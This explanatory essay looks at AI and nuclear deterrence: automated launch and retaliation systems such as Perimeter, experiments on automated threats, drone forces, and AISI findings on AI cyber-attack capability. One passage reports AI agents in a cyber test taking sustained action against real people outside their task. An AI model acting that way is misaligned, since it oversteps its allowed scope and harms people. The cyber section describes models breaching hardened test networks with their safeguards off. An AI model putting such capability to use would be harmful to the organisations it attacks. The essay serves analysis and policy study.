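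Calibration needs practice with known outcomes, and nuclear warning offers very little such practice. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether the forecast was right, but an officer at a missile-warning centre may spend a whole career seeing test launches and false alarms and never see a real attack. Each major software update also changes the system the officer has learned to judge. Exercises can help, although they depend on the same guesses about a real attack as the software's training data.

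### When faster analysis gives leaders more time

Speed can also allow more caution. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and detecting it, assessing the evidence and sending orders take up much of that time. If software assesses the evidence faster, the leader has longer to decide. Software can also compare data from many sensors and filter out some false alarms before they reach anyone with authority to launch.

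The table shows how this might work for a country that wants to launch before an attack lands. The figures are invented.

| Situation | Minutes until impact | Assessment | Sending orders and launching | Left for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | 10 | 8 | 12 |
| AI speeds up the assessment | 30 | 2 | 8 | 20 |
| The rival deploys faster weapons, no AI | 15 | 10 | 8 | none |
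| The rival deploys faster weapons, with AI | 15 | 2 | 8 | 5 |

AI gives the leader eight more minutes if the weapons stay the same. If the rival fields weapons that arrive in 15 minutes, AI still helps, but the leader has less time than before either change. A government in that position has good reason to adopt AI even though its situation has become more dangerous.

Faster analysis gives a commander more time to decide when something else, such as a missile's flight time, sets the deadline, and when the military leaves the saved minutes for the decision instead of using them to launch sooner. The extra time helps most if new evidence arrives before the deadline. During the 1983 false alarm, a few more minutes would have let the ground radars confirm that no missiles were coming.

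When the opponent's speed sets the deadline, faster analysis by one side leaves the other less time to decide. In a battle between ships or drone swarms, each side tries to decide and fire first. A commander who cuts a decision from a minute to ten seconds takes 50 seconds away from the opponent, who then has a reason to automate too. This pressure is weaker if the forces can survive being hit, because being slower than the enemy is then less dangerous.

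Horowitz gives several reasons to doubt that governments will automate recklessly. Militaries want systems that work, and they test them. The American armed forces have already been slower to adopt AI because it is hard to prove reliable. Leaders also dislike limiting their own choices about nuclear use. The 2022 American nuclear policy review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing a president's nuclear decisions, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons.

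These reasons are strongest for the decision to launch nuclear weapons, where the harm from a mistake is obvious. They are weaker for ship defences, drones and cyber tools, where a slow response may lose a battle and a single error looks tolerable. A promise to keep a person involved does not guarantee that the person will have time to think or a second source of information. Horowitz expects governments to take fewer risks with AI in nuclear forces when they are confident that those forces would survive an attack. A government that fears a disarming strike has the most reason to automate and would also be the least able to wait out a false alarm.

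The damage a false alarm could do also depends on how ready a country keeps its weapons. Chernavskikh and Palayer note that Russia and the United States can launch some of their nuclear weapons within minutes, while China and India typically store warheads away from their launchers in peacetime. If a software error caused a false alarm in India, officers would have time to find the error while crews were still fitting the warheads. India and China would lose that time if fear of a surprise attack led them to keep warheads on their missiles.

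## Would automated or uncrewed retaliation deter better?

A country's missiles can survive an attack and still never fire if the attack kills the leaders who could order a launch or cuts their links to the crews. The Soviet Union developed a partly automated system, Perimeter, to deal with this danger. Two American strategists have called for an AI-based equivalent, and Russia is developing an uncrewed nuclear torpedo. These systems could make retaliation more certain, but they would give people less control over it.

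### The Soviet Perimeter system

Horowitz and colleagues used interviews with former Soviet officers to describe how Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, would have worked:

1. Leaders switch the system on during a crisis.
2. Sensors monitor Soviet territory for the light, radiation, ground tremors and air pressure of a nuclear explosion.
3. If they detect one, the system checks whether it still has a link to the General Staff, the military high command.
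4. If no order to halt arrives within a set time, between about 15 minutes and an hour, the system passes launch authority to duty officers in an underground bunker.
5. The officers fire communication rockets, which fly over the country and transmit launch codes to missiles in their silos.

On this account, the machine bypasses the normal chain of command, but people still make the final decision. The design was also safer than launch on warning in one respect, since the satellite error of 1983 could not have triggered it when no bomb had exploded. A nuclear accident that also cut the link to Moscow might have triggered it, and the officers in the bunker would have had little way to tell the accident from an attack.

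Former officials give different accounts of how much of this existed. Some told interviewers that the Soviet Union studied the idea, and perhaps developed it, but never put it into service. Others said that it was active but were vague about how automatic it was. Both accounts may be true, since the first group may have meant a fully automatic version. Horowitz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the Soviet Union "may have built" such a system, while Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, state that Moscow deployed it. Some version of it may still be running.

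The Soviet Union did not tell the United States about Perimeter, and a threat cannot deter an attacker who doesn't know about it. According to the former officers, Soviet leaders wanted the system as a restraint on themselves. A leader who expects to die in the first minutes of an attack has a strong reason to launch on an uncertain warning. If he trusts that retaliation will follow even after his death, he can wait for better evidence.

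An example with invented figures shows how large this effect could be. A leader who launches at once loses 80, whether or not the alarm is real. If he waits, he loses nothing if the alarm is false, 85 if he is attacked and retaliates, and 160 if he is attacked and doesn't retaliate. If he thinks retaliation has only a 20 per cent chance of going ahead after an attack, his expected loss from waiting out a real attack is 145, so he launches once he thinks the alarm is more than 55 per cent likely to be real. If Perimeter raises that chance to 90 per cent, the expected loss falls to 92.5, and he holds back until he is about 86 per cent sure.

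Because Perimeter was secret, only the Soviet side benefited from it. An American president who did not know about the system could still have believed that killing the Soviet leadership would prevent retaliation. Announcing it might have corrected that belief, but American planners would also have learned which sensors and rockets to attack.

### The proposal for an American equivalent

The United States had automated part of the same process. From 1968, it had a command system that a person had to start, but that could then keep transmitting launch orders to US forces even if an attack destroyed the command centres.

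In 2019 the nuclear strategists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence", and they repeated the case in a later article. As Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) summarise the argument in *Out of the Loop*, hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave a president much less time to respond than Cold War missiles did, so a first strike might cripple the American command network before anyone could order retaliation.

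How much an automated system would help depends on when it acts. If it waits until it detects nuclear explosions, as Perimeter did, its speed matters little, because it can use only the weapons that survive. Missile submarines at sea would survive in any case, and they can fire hours or days later if an order reaches them. If the system launches on warning, it can fire silo-based missiles before they are destroyed, but it could also start a war by mistake. The argument that leaders have less and less time to decide mainly supports this more dangerous version.

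A president can also make sure the order to retaliate can still be given without automating it, by authorizing subordinates in advance to launch, which is called predelegation. Presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did this for various circumstances. An officer with this authority might launch without good reason, but can also notice when something makes no sense.

The political scientist Scott Sagan describes two conflicting demands on nuclear forces, which must always be able to launch on command but must never launch by accident or without authority. He considers it effectively impossible to meet both. Automated retaliation makes the first demand easier to meet and the second harder.

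*Error* is the most obvious risk. An automated flight-control system on Boeing's 737 MAX caused two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019, even though engineers can test airliners in real flight. A retaliation system would face its first real test in a nuclear war. To be worth having, it would have to prevent nuclear wars more often than it caused them. If it prevented one every 2,000 years on average, operators would need about 6,000 years without a mistaken launch to be 95 per cent confident that it caused wars less often than that. Simulated attacks can replace only some of that experience.

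An earlier Soviet program shows how the data can go wrong. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, developed VRYAN to compare American and Soviet strength and to identify when Soviet leaders would have to strike first to stop the United States gaining decisive superiority. Intelligence officers tended to submit reports that fitted their leaders' fears. Horowitz and colleagues recount that the program's results then reinforced those fears, and that in 1983 Moscow allegedly raised the readiness of some forces because it suspected that Able Archer, a NATO exercise, was cover for an attack. VRYAN controlled no weapons, but the same data would have been far more dangerous in a system that did.

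Automation can also make an accidental launch worse. After the Cold War, Russia stopped aiming its missiles at the United States in peacetime, but it reportedly programmed them to return to their wartime targets if they launched without a flight plan. This saves time in a deliberate launch, but it would also send an accidentally launched missile to an American target.

*Hacking* could let an enemy disable the system before attacking, or let a third party trick it into starting a war between two others. Keeping it off the internet would help but would not be enough, since the Stuxnet malware reached Iranian nuclear equipment that had no internet connection. Schwartz and Horowitz also cite war games in which military officers, officials and academics could exploit a weakness in an opponent's nuclear command network. Many chose to do so, and in one scenario 11 to 21 per cent of the groups with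 such an exploit launched a nuclear attack. A system meant to guarantee retaliation might therefore tempt an opponent to attack if they thought they could switch it off.

*Loss of control* remains a problem even if the software works perfectly, because an enemy could interfere with any channel that lets leaders stop the system. The same is true of drones that can fight without a radio link. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams expect AI to make nuclear operations safer in several ways, but they still want a person to make every decision to use nuclear weapons.

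### Experiments on automated threats

A government might want a machine that is hard to stop for a different reason. It is hard to threaten a nuclear-armed opponent credibly, because carrying out the threat would be suicidal and the opponent knows it. Schelling proposed creating a risk that both sides share. If two climbers are roped together, one cannot credibly threaten to jump, but he can frighten the other by moving closer to the edge. Automation could make even the suicidal threat credible, because a computer does not hesitate over such an order unless someone has programmed it to.

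Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested this idea with a scenario set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, which Britain must help defend as a fellow NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version he controls the launch, and in the other AI launches automatically if Russian sensors detect the NATO attack. In both versions, British and American intelligence confirm that he has given the order.

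The researchers asked how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked, whether Britain should join the attack anyway, and how likely Russia was to launch by accident. They measured how the answers differed when the threat was automated rather than under Putin's control.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 members of the British public | About 1,060 members of the British public | 117 British MPs |
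| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| Belief that Russia would carry out the threat | Up 12.3 percentage points | Up | No clear change, about 39 per cent either way |
| Willingness to back down | Up; 20 per cent strongly opposed joining the attack, against 10.9 per cent | No clear change | Up; support for joining the attack fell by about 9 points |
| Fear of an accidental launch | Up more than 13 points | Up | No clear change |

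Only the first study found that automation made people both more likely to believe the threat and more willing to back down. It also used the strongest wording, telling participants that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The second study removed that sentence, and the effect on willingness to back down became too uncertain to distinguish from chance. Schwartz and Horowitz's later commentary reports, without distinguishing between the studies, that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down.

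The MPs' answers are the most relevant to policy and the hardest to explain. The MPs did not think Russia was more likely to carry out an automated threat, yet about ten fewer of the 117 wanted to defy it. On the full seven-point scale of support, the difference was only 0.18 points, according to the 2025 version of the paper. Each MP read both versions of the threat, in random order, so the study could compare each person's two answers, which makes a small sample more informative.

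Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for a machine, which nobody can bargain with, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented automated threat would give them a better excuse to offer voters for backing down. The first explanation requires some dislike of uncertain odds, because someone who only multiplied the probability by the harm would have answered the same way both times. The experiment does not show which explanation is right.

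Even in the first study, 42 to 47 per cent of the public supported joining the attack, depending on the version. Making the threat explicit may also matter about as much as automating it. In the first study's 2025 version, 35 per cent of participants thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon after a vague warning, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit nuclear threat of either kind.

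In a real crisis, Russia would have to convince NATO that it had switched the system on. In the experiment, Western intelligence confirmed that it had. Horowitz and colleagues compare an automated threat that nobody can verify to tearing out the steering wheel in a game of chicken without being able to throw it out of the window, so the other driver doesn't know that control has been given up. A government might demonstrate or announce the system, but its opponent could still suspect a hidden override.

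The experiments also provide little evidence about Lowther and McGiffin's proposal. They tested a threat to use nuclear weapons first in support of an invasion, which is hard to believe because carrying it out would invite ruin. A country that has already suffered a nuclear attack has much less left to lose, so its threat to retaliate is easier to believe. An attacker may instead doubt whether the country will still be able to retaliate, and no experiment has tested how much automation would change that.

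### Will insecure states accept riskier automation?

In a 2019 paper, Horowitz and colleagues introduced the hypothesis that insecure states will take more risks with automation, and Horowitz develops it in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. If sensors miss an attack, a government with secure forces loses little, but one with exposed forces may lose its whole deterrent, so it has more reason to tolerate false alarms.

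Horowitz thinks states with small arsenals that a stronger enemy might hope to destroy may be more tempted to automate. North Korea is one such state, and Pakistan may be another. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law calls for an "automatic and immediate" nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system, though this may describe standing orders to officers rather than a machine. China may also be tempted. Horowitz and colleagues report that Chinese officials worry more about missing a real attack than about a false alarm, and that China is investing in AI to help its forces recognise an attack sooner.

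Russia is harder to explain, because it has hundreds of missiles and more interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons than any other country. Horowitz points to its weakness in conventional forces, which may make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. The Soviet Union had thousands of warheads when it worked on Perimeter in the 1980s, but its leaders feared for their own survival. The hypothesis can cover these cases if "second strike" includes command as well as weapons. But if any fear a government expresses also counts as insecurity, almost no case could contradict the hypothesis.

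Horowitz calls this an empirical question that the coming years will help answer. A fair test would measure a government's confidence before it decides whether to automate. Signs of confidence could include how many submarines it keeps at sea or how its officials discuss a disarming strike in private records. The test would also separate risky automation, such as a launch without human approval, from safer kinds, such as software that checks a radar for faults.

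China may be a useful test of the hypothesis. Schwartz and Horowitz expect its arsenal to grow from about 600 warheads to about 1,500 by 2035. If the hypothesis is right and this growth makes Chinese leaders more confident, they should become less willing to automate launch decisions. If they automate more anyway, the reason is probably something else, possibly the type of government. An autocrat who fears a coup may want automation so that fewer officers control nuclear weapons, even if the weapons are safe from foreign attack.

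Secrecy will make any test difficult. Historians still cannot establish how automatic Perimeter was, decades after its designers began giving interviews. Researchers could run experiments that give officials scenarios in which the country's arsenal is more or less secure, then ask which automated systems they would accept. These experiments would test the reasoning, but not what governments do.

### Poseidon and other uncrewed nuclear carriers

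Horowitz suggests that an uncrewed bomber refuelling in the air might fly for weeks or months, and an uncrewed underwater vehicle might stay at sea for years, because neither has a crew to feed or relieve. A country with only a few bombers or submarines could then keep more of its weapons away from the bases where an attacker would look first.

Russia's Poseidon, formerly called Status-6, is the best-known uncrewed retaliatory weapon. Putin described it in 2018 as an uncrewed underwater vehicle that could carry a very large nuclear weapon. It is closer to a torpedo than a submarine, but in theory Russia could leave one near an enemy's coast for years. It crosses an ocean much more slowly than a missile, but speed matters little for retaliation, and it avoids missile defences.

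Poseidon's value to Russia's second strike depends on how Russia uses it. If it stays aboard a crewed submarine until someone orders a launch, it survives only if the submarine does. That submarine could have carried missiles instead, so Poseidon's main benefit in this case is getting past defences. If Russia sends it out in advance, it can survive the loss of its base and mother ship, but a nuclear weapon is then at sea with nobody aboard.

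An uncrewed underwater weapon would be hard to control. Because radio hardly works under water, its owner could not easily check its position, cancel its orders or learn that it had broken down. An enemy might find and capture it, as China did with an unarmed American underwater drone in 2016. If it were programmed to attack when it lost contact, a communications failure could start a war, which is the danger that the fail-safe rule for Cold War bombers was meant to avoid. If it had to wait for a launch signal, an enemy could try to block the signal, and the weapon would lose much of its advantage over a crewed submarine. A rival that discovered one near its coast might also take it for the start of an attack, because the weapon could strike a port with almost no warning.

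American commanders have preferred to keep crews aboard. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who led the Air Force's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, said of the planned B-21 bomber's nuclear mission, "I like the man in the loop." Horowitz expects most countries to agree because they will not want less control over their nuclear weapons. He admits that Russia is a large exception.

Poseidon's status remains uncertain in 2026. In October 2025 Putin announced that Russia had launched one from a submarine and run its nuclear power unit for a time. Even if that is accurate, a short run does not show that the vehicle could wait at sea for years or reliably obey an order afterward. In March 2026 Horowitz still described its existence and readiness as disputed. In August, Schwartz and Horowitz listed nuclear-armed underwater drones among the weapons Russia was still developing.

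### Could surviving swarms take the place of nuclear weapons?

A country without nuclear weapons might hope to use thousands of hidden drones to deter an attack. Dispersing the drones could help enough of them survive, but what they could do afterwards is the harder problem.

*Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (Kallenborn, 2020), a study for the US Air Force's Air University, finds that drone swarms could kill large numbers of people very effectively, especially where the targets have little protection. Kallenborn classes armed, fully autonomous swarms as weapons of mass destruction, partly because they could not reliably tell civilians from soldiers. But he expects them to be a poor strategic deterrent because many kinds of defence work against drones. Nuclear weapons are therefore likely to remain more reliable.

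Drones in a swarm have to exchange information, so an enemy can jam their signals or exploit a flaw in the software that coordinates them. Drones that follow separate, pre-programmed routes avoid this weakness but cannot adapt together, and physical defences can still stop them. Sheltering indoors also protects people much better from a small drone than from a nuclear explosion.

Comparing drones with nuclear warheads shows why the reliability of retaliation matters so much. If 10,000 small drones strike an attacker's city in retaliation, 80 per cent get through and half of those kill one person each, 4,000 people die. If the attacker improves its defences so that only 5 per cent get through, the toll drops to 250. If 20 nuclear warheads are aimed at its cities instead and defences stop 90 per cent of them, two still get through and could kill hundreds of thousands of people. An attacker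 may therefore persuade itself that it can survive the drones, but it can hardly believe that about the warheads.

Small drones that survive an attack at home may also lack the range to reach the attacker's cities. Larger ones can travel further, but Kallenborn notes that better range and payload are likely to raise their cost, which reduces the advantage of having many. A country could hide small drones inside its rival's territory beforehand, as Ukraine did in Russia, but it would have to keep them secret and working for years.

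Conventional retaliation can still deter some attacks. A government may decide against seizing an island if surviving drones would sink its landing ships, and Kallenborn thinks swarms could sometimes help keep an enemy out of an area. A stronger, determined opponent is harder to deter. Iran's missile retaliation in June 2025 did not stop Israel and the United States from attacking again eight months later. However, Iran had lost many launchers by then, and a larger or better-hidden force might have been a better deterrent.

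## What would an AI-enabled force need to survive a sudden attack?

Wohlstetter's six hurdles for bombers and missiles apply equally to drones and the software that runs them. An AI-enabled force must be affordable to keep ready, survive the attack, receive an order to respond, reach the enemy, get past the defences and do enough damage to matter. Drones can be cheap enough to scatter widely, which helps them survive. But they may all run the same software, and an enemy that finds a flaw in it could disable the whole force without locating a single drone.

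### Keeping the force ready in peacetime

For a dispersed force, the sites may cost more than the weapons. In a hypothetical example, a thousand drones at 20,000 dollars each would cost 20 million dollars, or 4 million a year if they last five years. Spreading them over 300 sites would cost 30 million a year if each site needs 100,000 dollars a year for rent, guards and technicians. A government that budgets only for the drones will probably keep them in a few depots.

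Scattering weapons also creates more places where an accident could happen. Wohlstetter warned that forces relying on extreme decentralisation of control would have accidents over a long peace, and that these would cause serious political problems. If each of the 300 sites has a one-in-10,000 chance per year of launching by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken launch is about 3 per cent a year and 26 per cent over ten years. Storing explosives separately from the drones would reduce the risk, but crews would then need time to arm the drones.

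Software adds its own peacetime risks. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI models, describes in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) how AI agents in a cyber test took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. Those agents controlled no weapons, but the incident is a reason to put a physical barrier between software and a launcher, such as a switch that only a person can close.

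### Surviving the attack

*Deterring or Spiralling?* (Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto, 2025) lists five ways to protect a second strike, but says none of them makes it invulnerable: redundancy, concealment, mobility, hardening and delegation of launch authority.

*Dispersal* was expensive for bombers because a cheap missile could destroy a whole squadron. With drones, an attack can cost more than what it destroys. In the example above, each site holds about 67,000 dollars' worth of drones. An attacker that needs a million-dollar missile for each site spends about 15 times what it destroys. If two 20,000-dollar drones can destroy a site, the attacker spends less than it destroys. Dispersal therefore works best when sites are out of reach of cheap weapons or hard for them to find.

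Wohlstetter also pointed out that dispersed targets need only be further apart than the lethal diameter of the enemy's bombs. Parking aircraft in separate bays on one airfield may be enough against small drones, but it would not protect them from a nuclear warhead.

*Decoys* make the attacker waste weapons. Suppose an attacker has 200 missiles, each with an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target, and the defender has 100 launchers in known positions. Two missiles per launcher would destroy 96 of them. If the defender adds 300 decoys that the attacker cannot distinguish from launchers, the 200 missiles hit about 50 real launchers and destroy 40, so 60 survive instead of 4. If a decoy costs a tenth as much as a launcher, the 300 decoys cost as much as 30 launchers.

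Decoys lose their advantage if the attacker finds one reliable difference between them and the real systems. A decoy that looks right in a photograph may be too cold at night, emit no radio signals or never move. Crews have to drive the decoys around and service them like the real systems to maintain the deception, so decoys cost more than their purchase price suggests.

*Hardening* suits equipment that is too big or expensive to scatter, such as bombers, repair workshops and data centres. A light shelter can stop a drone carrying a few hundred grams of explosive but not a large missile. A shelter also shows the enemy where to aim. A data centre's power supply and cooling need protection too, because the computers will soon stop without them.

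*Stocks, repair and replacement production* determine how long the surviving force can fight. If 400 drones survive and the force uses 100 a day, it runs out in four days. A factory making 60 a day would extend that to ten days. But a factory is a large fixed target and can add few drones in the first hours, so a hidden stock of finished drones is worth more after a sudden attack. Production becomes more important in a long war, partly because stored drones go out of date as the enemy learns to jam them.

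The force must also be able to restore its software after an attack. If an attack corrupts the software on 600 drones and ten teams each take 20 minutes to reload one drone, restoring them all takes 20 hours. The teams can start only if they have clean copies of the software that the attacker could not reach. Copies on the same network as the originals may be corrupt too.

### Deciding and passing on the order

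RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, a Cold War paper, argues that deterrence requires a command and control system that can survive the attack it is meant to deter. It also treats positive signals (explicit orders to act) as essential once weapons are numerous and dispersed, because without them an accident or miscalculation could start a war.

Backup communication links add less protection if they share a point of failure. Suppose that after an attack a satellite link has a 30 per cent chance of working, a buried cable 50 per cent and long-range radio 60 per cent. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 86 per cent. If all three also depend on one building that has a 50 per cent chance of surviving, that chance falls to 43 per cent. Couriers are slow, but an enemy cannot jam them, and they may be good enough for a force that can wait.

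Commanders also need procedures that work without AI. SIPRI lists "operator deskilling", in which people who rely on a system lose the ability to do its job, among the weaknesses of military AI. A headquarters that assigns 200 targets an hour with software might manage 20 by hand. That is enough if the retaliation plan requires 10 targets in the first hour, but not if it requires 100. Planners should decide the smallest acceptable response and give staff enough practice to carry it out with maps, radios and printed target lists, although this takes time away from training on the faster system.

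What a drone does when it loses contact depends on what it was doing before:

- A drone in its launcher should stay there. Silence should never count as an order to launch.
- A drone on patrol should return or land.
- A drone that a person has sent against a particular target may continue, but only within a set area and time. After that it should disarm itself.

If the submersible's orders in Leys's scenario had expired after three days, it would have been harmless by the ceasefire and would not have sunk the Chinese cruiser. But an enemy who knows the time limit can jam communications until it passes. Commanders could extend the orders with a short coded message over any surviving route.

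An order to halt needs as much protection as an order to fire, because an intruder who can forge halt orders can disable the force without destroying anything.

### Reaching the enemy and doing damage

Drones that survive an attack are useful only if they can reach worthwhile targets. Short-range drones hidden deep inside a large country may be safe but too far away to strike back. Many drones also navigate by satellite signals, which an enemy will probably jam, so they need another method, such as comparing the ground below with stored images. These images must be reasonably recent, because bombing, snow and new buildings change how the ground looks.

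Getting past defences depends on timing as well as numbers. If 336 drones arrive within one hour at a base that can stop 100 an hour, 236 get through. If they arrive evenly over four hours, the base faces only 84 an hour and can stop them all. Scattered units with damaged communications will find it hard to arrive together, so an enemy that attacks their command network also makes its own air defences more effective. A schedule agreed in advance can help, since each unit then needs only a clock and one short order.

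To do much damage, drones retaliating with small explosives have to hit fragile and valuable targets, such as radars, fuel pumps and parked aircraft. The attacker chose when to start the war, so it may have moved its aircraft or put them under cover beforehand. Software that recognises targets can help drones find aircraft that have moved, but not aircraft inside concrete shelters.

The table follows 1,000 drones through the wartime hurdles, using invented chances.

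| Hurdle | Chance of clearing it | Drones left |
|---|---|---|
| Survive the attack | 60% | 600 |
| Receive the order | 70% | 420 |
| Reach the target area | 80% | 336 |
| Get past the defences | 40% | 134 |
| Do the intended damage | 50% | 67 |

Raising any one of these chances by a tenth, for example from 60 to 66 per cent, would raise the final number by a tenth, so the cheapest such improvement is the best. But the average of 67 is misleading if every drone depends on the same order, because there is then a 70 per cent chance that 96 drones succeed and a 30 per cent chance that none do.

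### When one flaw disables every unit

Suppose a country has five forces, and each has a 20 per cent chance of being out of action after a cyber attack. If they fail independently, the chance that all five fail is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. If the only danger is a single flaw that all five share, the chance is one in five. An average of one force fails in either case, so a planner who looks only at averages will see no difference.

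Even a small shared risk can account for most of the chance of losing all five forces. Suppose a common flaw has a 5 per cent chance of disabling all five, and separate faults account for the rest of each force's 20 per cent chance of failure. The chance of losing all five is then about 5 per cent, more than 150 times what it would be if the failures were independent. A country that has removed most of its shared weaknesses may therefore still face most of the risk of losing every force at once.

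Buying from several suppliers reduces the risk from one supplier's mistake or one corrupted update. It helps less than it appears to if the suppliers all use the same chips, navigation module or free software library. Using different AI models guards against a fault found in only one of them, but the same unfamiliar camouflage may fool them all if they share the same training images. Different training data would help with camouflage but not with fog. Using different models also won't help if one stolen password opens every command link.

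Five different systems also need five sets of spare parts, tests and specialists. Spreading the same security budget over them might raise each one's chance of failure from 20 to 35 per cent. If the failures really are independent, the chance that all five fail would still be only about 0.5 per cent, so diversity is worthwhile if the goal is to keep at least one system working.

But diversity makes partial failures more common. If five independent systems each have a 20 per cent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 67 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for the single shared flaw. That is acceptable if a failed drone stays on the ground, but much worse if it attacks by mistake, because one such attack may be enough to start a war. A force can also use diversity to prevent mistaken attacks, by requiring two differently built systems and a person to agree before anything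 fires.

Software updates create a similar conflict. Installing a new version everywhere at once fixes a known vulnerability quickly, but it may also put a new fault in every vehicle. Keeping some vehicles on the old version limits that risk but leaves them with the known vulnerability. A reasonable compromise is to update in groups over several hours and keep a tested copy of the previous version that crews can restore by hand.

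Cyber attacks can do more than disable a force. SIPRI also describes attacks that make a model misjudge threats and attacks that extract sensitive data, which could help an enemy locate important sites. If a planning system stores the locations of all 300 launch sites, stealing that data could undo the protection of dispersal. Giving each regional headquarters only the locations of its own sites would limit the loss, but it would make coordinated attacks harder to plan.

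### How fast has the cyber threat grown?

In April 2026, AISI said that two years earlier the best models "could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks". Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported the remark and that Anthropic's model had become the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures progress by the length of the tasks, in human expert hours, that models can complete 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. The length would grow about 2.8-fold in a year at the slower rate and about 5.9-fold at the faster one. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

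These estimates are rough. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models completed nearly all of them, so the test can no longer measure the limits of their abilities. AISI also limited how much text each model could process, which made the results comparable over time but understated what the models can do.

AISI also runs cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In the spring, Mythos Preview completed one range in six of ten attempts and a harder one in three of ten. Both were small, had no active defences and gave the model a starting point inside the network. AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research and has stronger protections and no planted way in. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI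 models had solved it without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

AISI took five months to design, build and secure the cybersecurity range, and OpenAI's models solved it the first time AISI used it (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The median successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

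Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the ways in which the test was easier than a real attack:

- AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks.
- Automated protection was running, but no people or AI were watching for intruders and responding.
- One standard protection was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest security updates.
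- A configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.
- The models had only one narrow goal.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises on computer security, said the results did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC also suggested that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI called its findings a lower limit, since more computing power or human guidance could improve the models' performance.

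Companies report similar findings but disagree about hardened systems. OpenAI defines its "Critical" level partly as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention. It first said it could not rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra, then classed the model as Critical in September 2026. OpenAI reported that Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws in one evaluation.

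*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside tester Irregular, was more cautious. It concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets, though OpenAI and Irregular may not mean the same thing by "hardened". On tasks that involve evading detection, Irregular scored Astra at 52 per cent and the older GPT-5.6 Sol at 51, so the model had improved much more at breaking in than at staying hidden. That matters for a defended network, where someone may notice the intrusion before it does damage.

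None of these tests used a defended military network. Such a network may have equipment that no model has practised on, no internet connection and staff who watch it around the clock. It may also contain old software that is hard to update. Based on these results, a military should expect more and cheaper attempted attacks, but it cannot estimate the probability that one would disable its forces.

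The results apply more directly to the companies that write and maintain drone software. Their office networks resemble Zero Energy more than a missile site does, and a corrupted update from one of them could reach every vehicle. Help Net Security reports that the NCSC thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves. The Jakarta Post reported that AI-assisted attacks have already targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, but it did not say how far they succeeded.

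Military purchasing is slow compared with AI progress. If the length of task a model could handle kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would grow about 34-fold in the two years it might take to order and deliver a new drone. AISI warns against treating this trend as a forecast. Even so, the NCSC expects freely available models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027, and it advises organisations to treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

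Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, and much of the NCSC's advice would suit a military. The NCSC recommends fixing known flaws within hours, disconnecting systems that nobody can monitor, planning how to isolate and restore damaged systems, and rehearsing the response. A drone force can follow this advice only if its contracts let crews change the software within hours.

### Which measures protect without threatening?

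A government can often gain the same ability to retaliate in a way that reassures its rival or in a way that alarms it. Suppose it has 1,000 drones and expects 300 to survive an attack. It could raise the number of survivors to 600 by buying another 1,000 drones and keeping them equally exposed, or by hiding the original 1,000 well enough that 60 per cent survive. If it buys more drones, the rival faces a possible first strike by 2,000 of them, compared with 1,000 if it hides the ones it has.

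| Measure | How it helps retaliation | How a rival may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Shelters and concealment | More weapons survive | Little added threat |
| Decoys | The attacker wastes weapons | Little added threat if the rival knows that many are decoys |
| Repair crews, spare parts and software backups | The force recovers sooner | Little added threat at the start of a war, but more endurance in a long one |
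| Backup command posts | Orders still get through | Reassuring if staffed all year, alarming if suddenly occupied |
| More strike drones | More survive if the same share is lost | A larger first strike |
| Dispersal during a crisis | Weapons leave known targets | Possible preparation for an attack |
| Predelegation of authority to fire | The force can respond without its leaders | More people or machines able to start a war |

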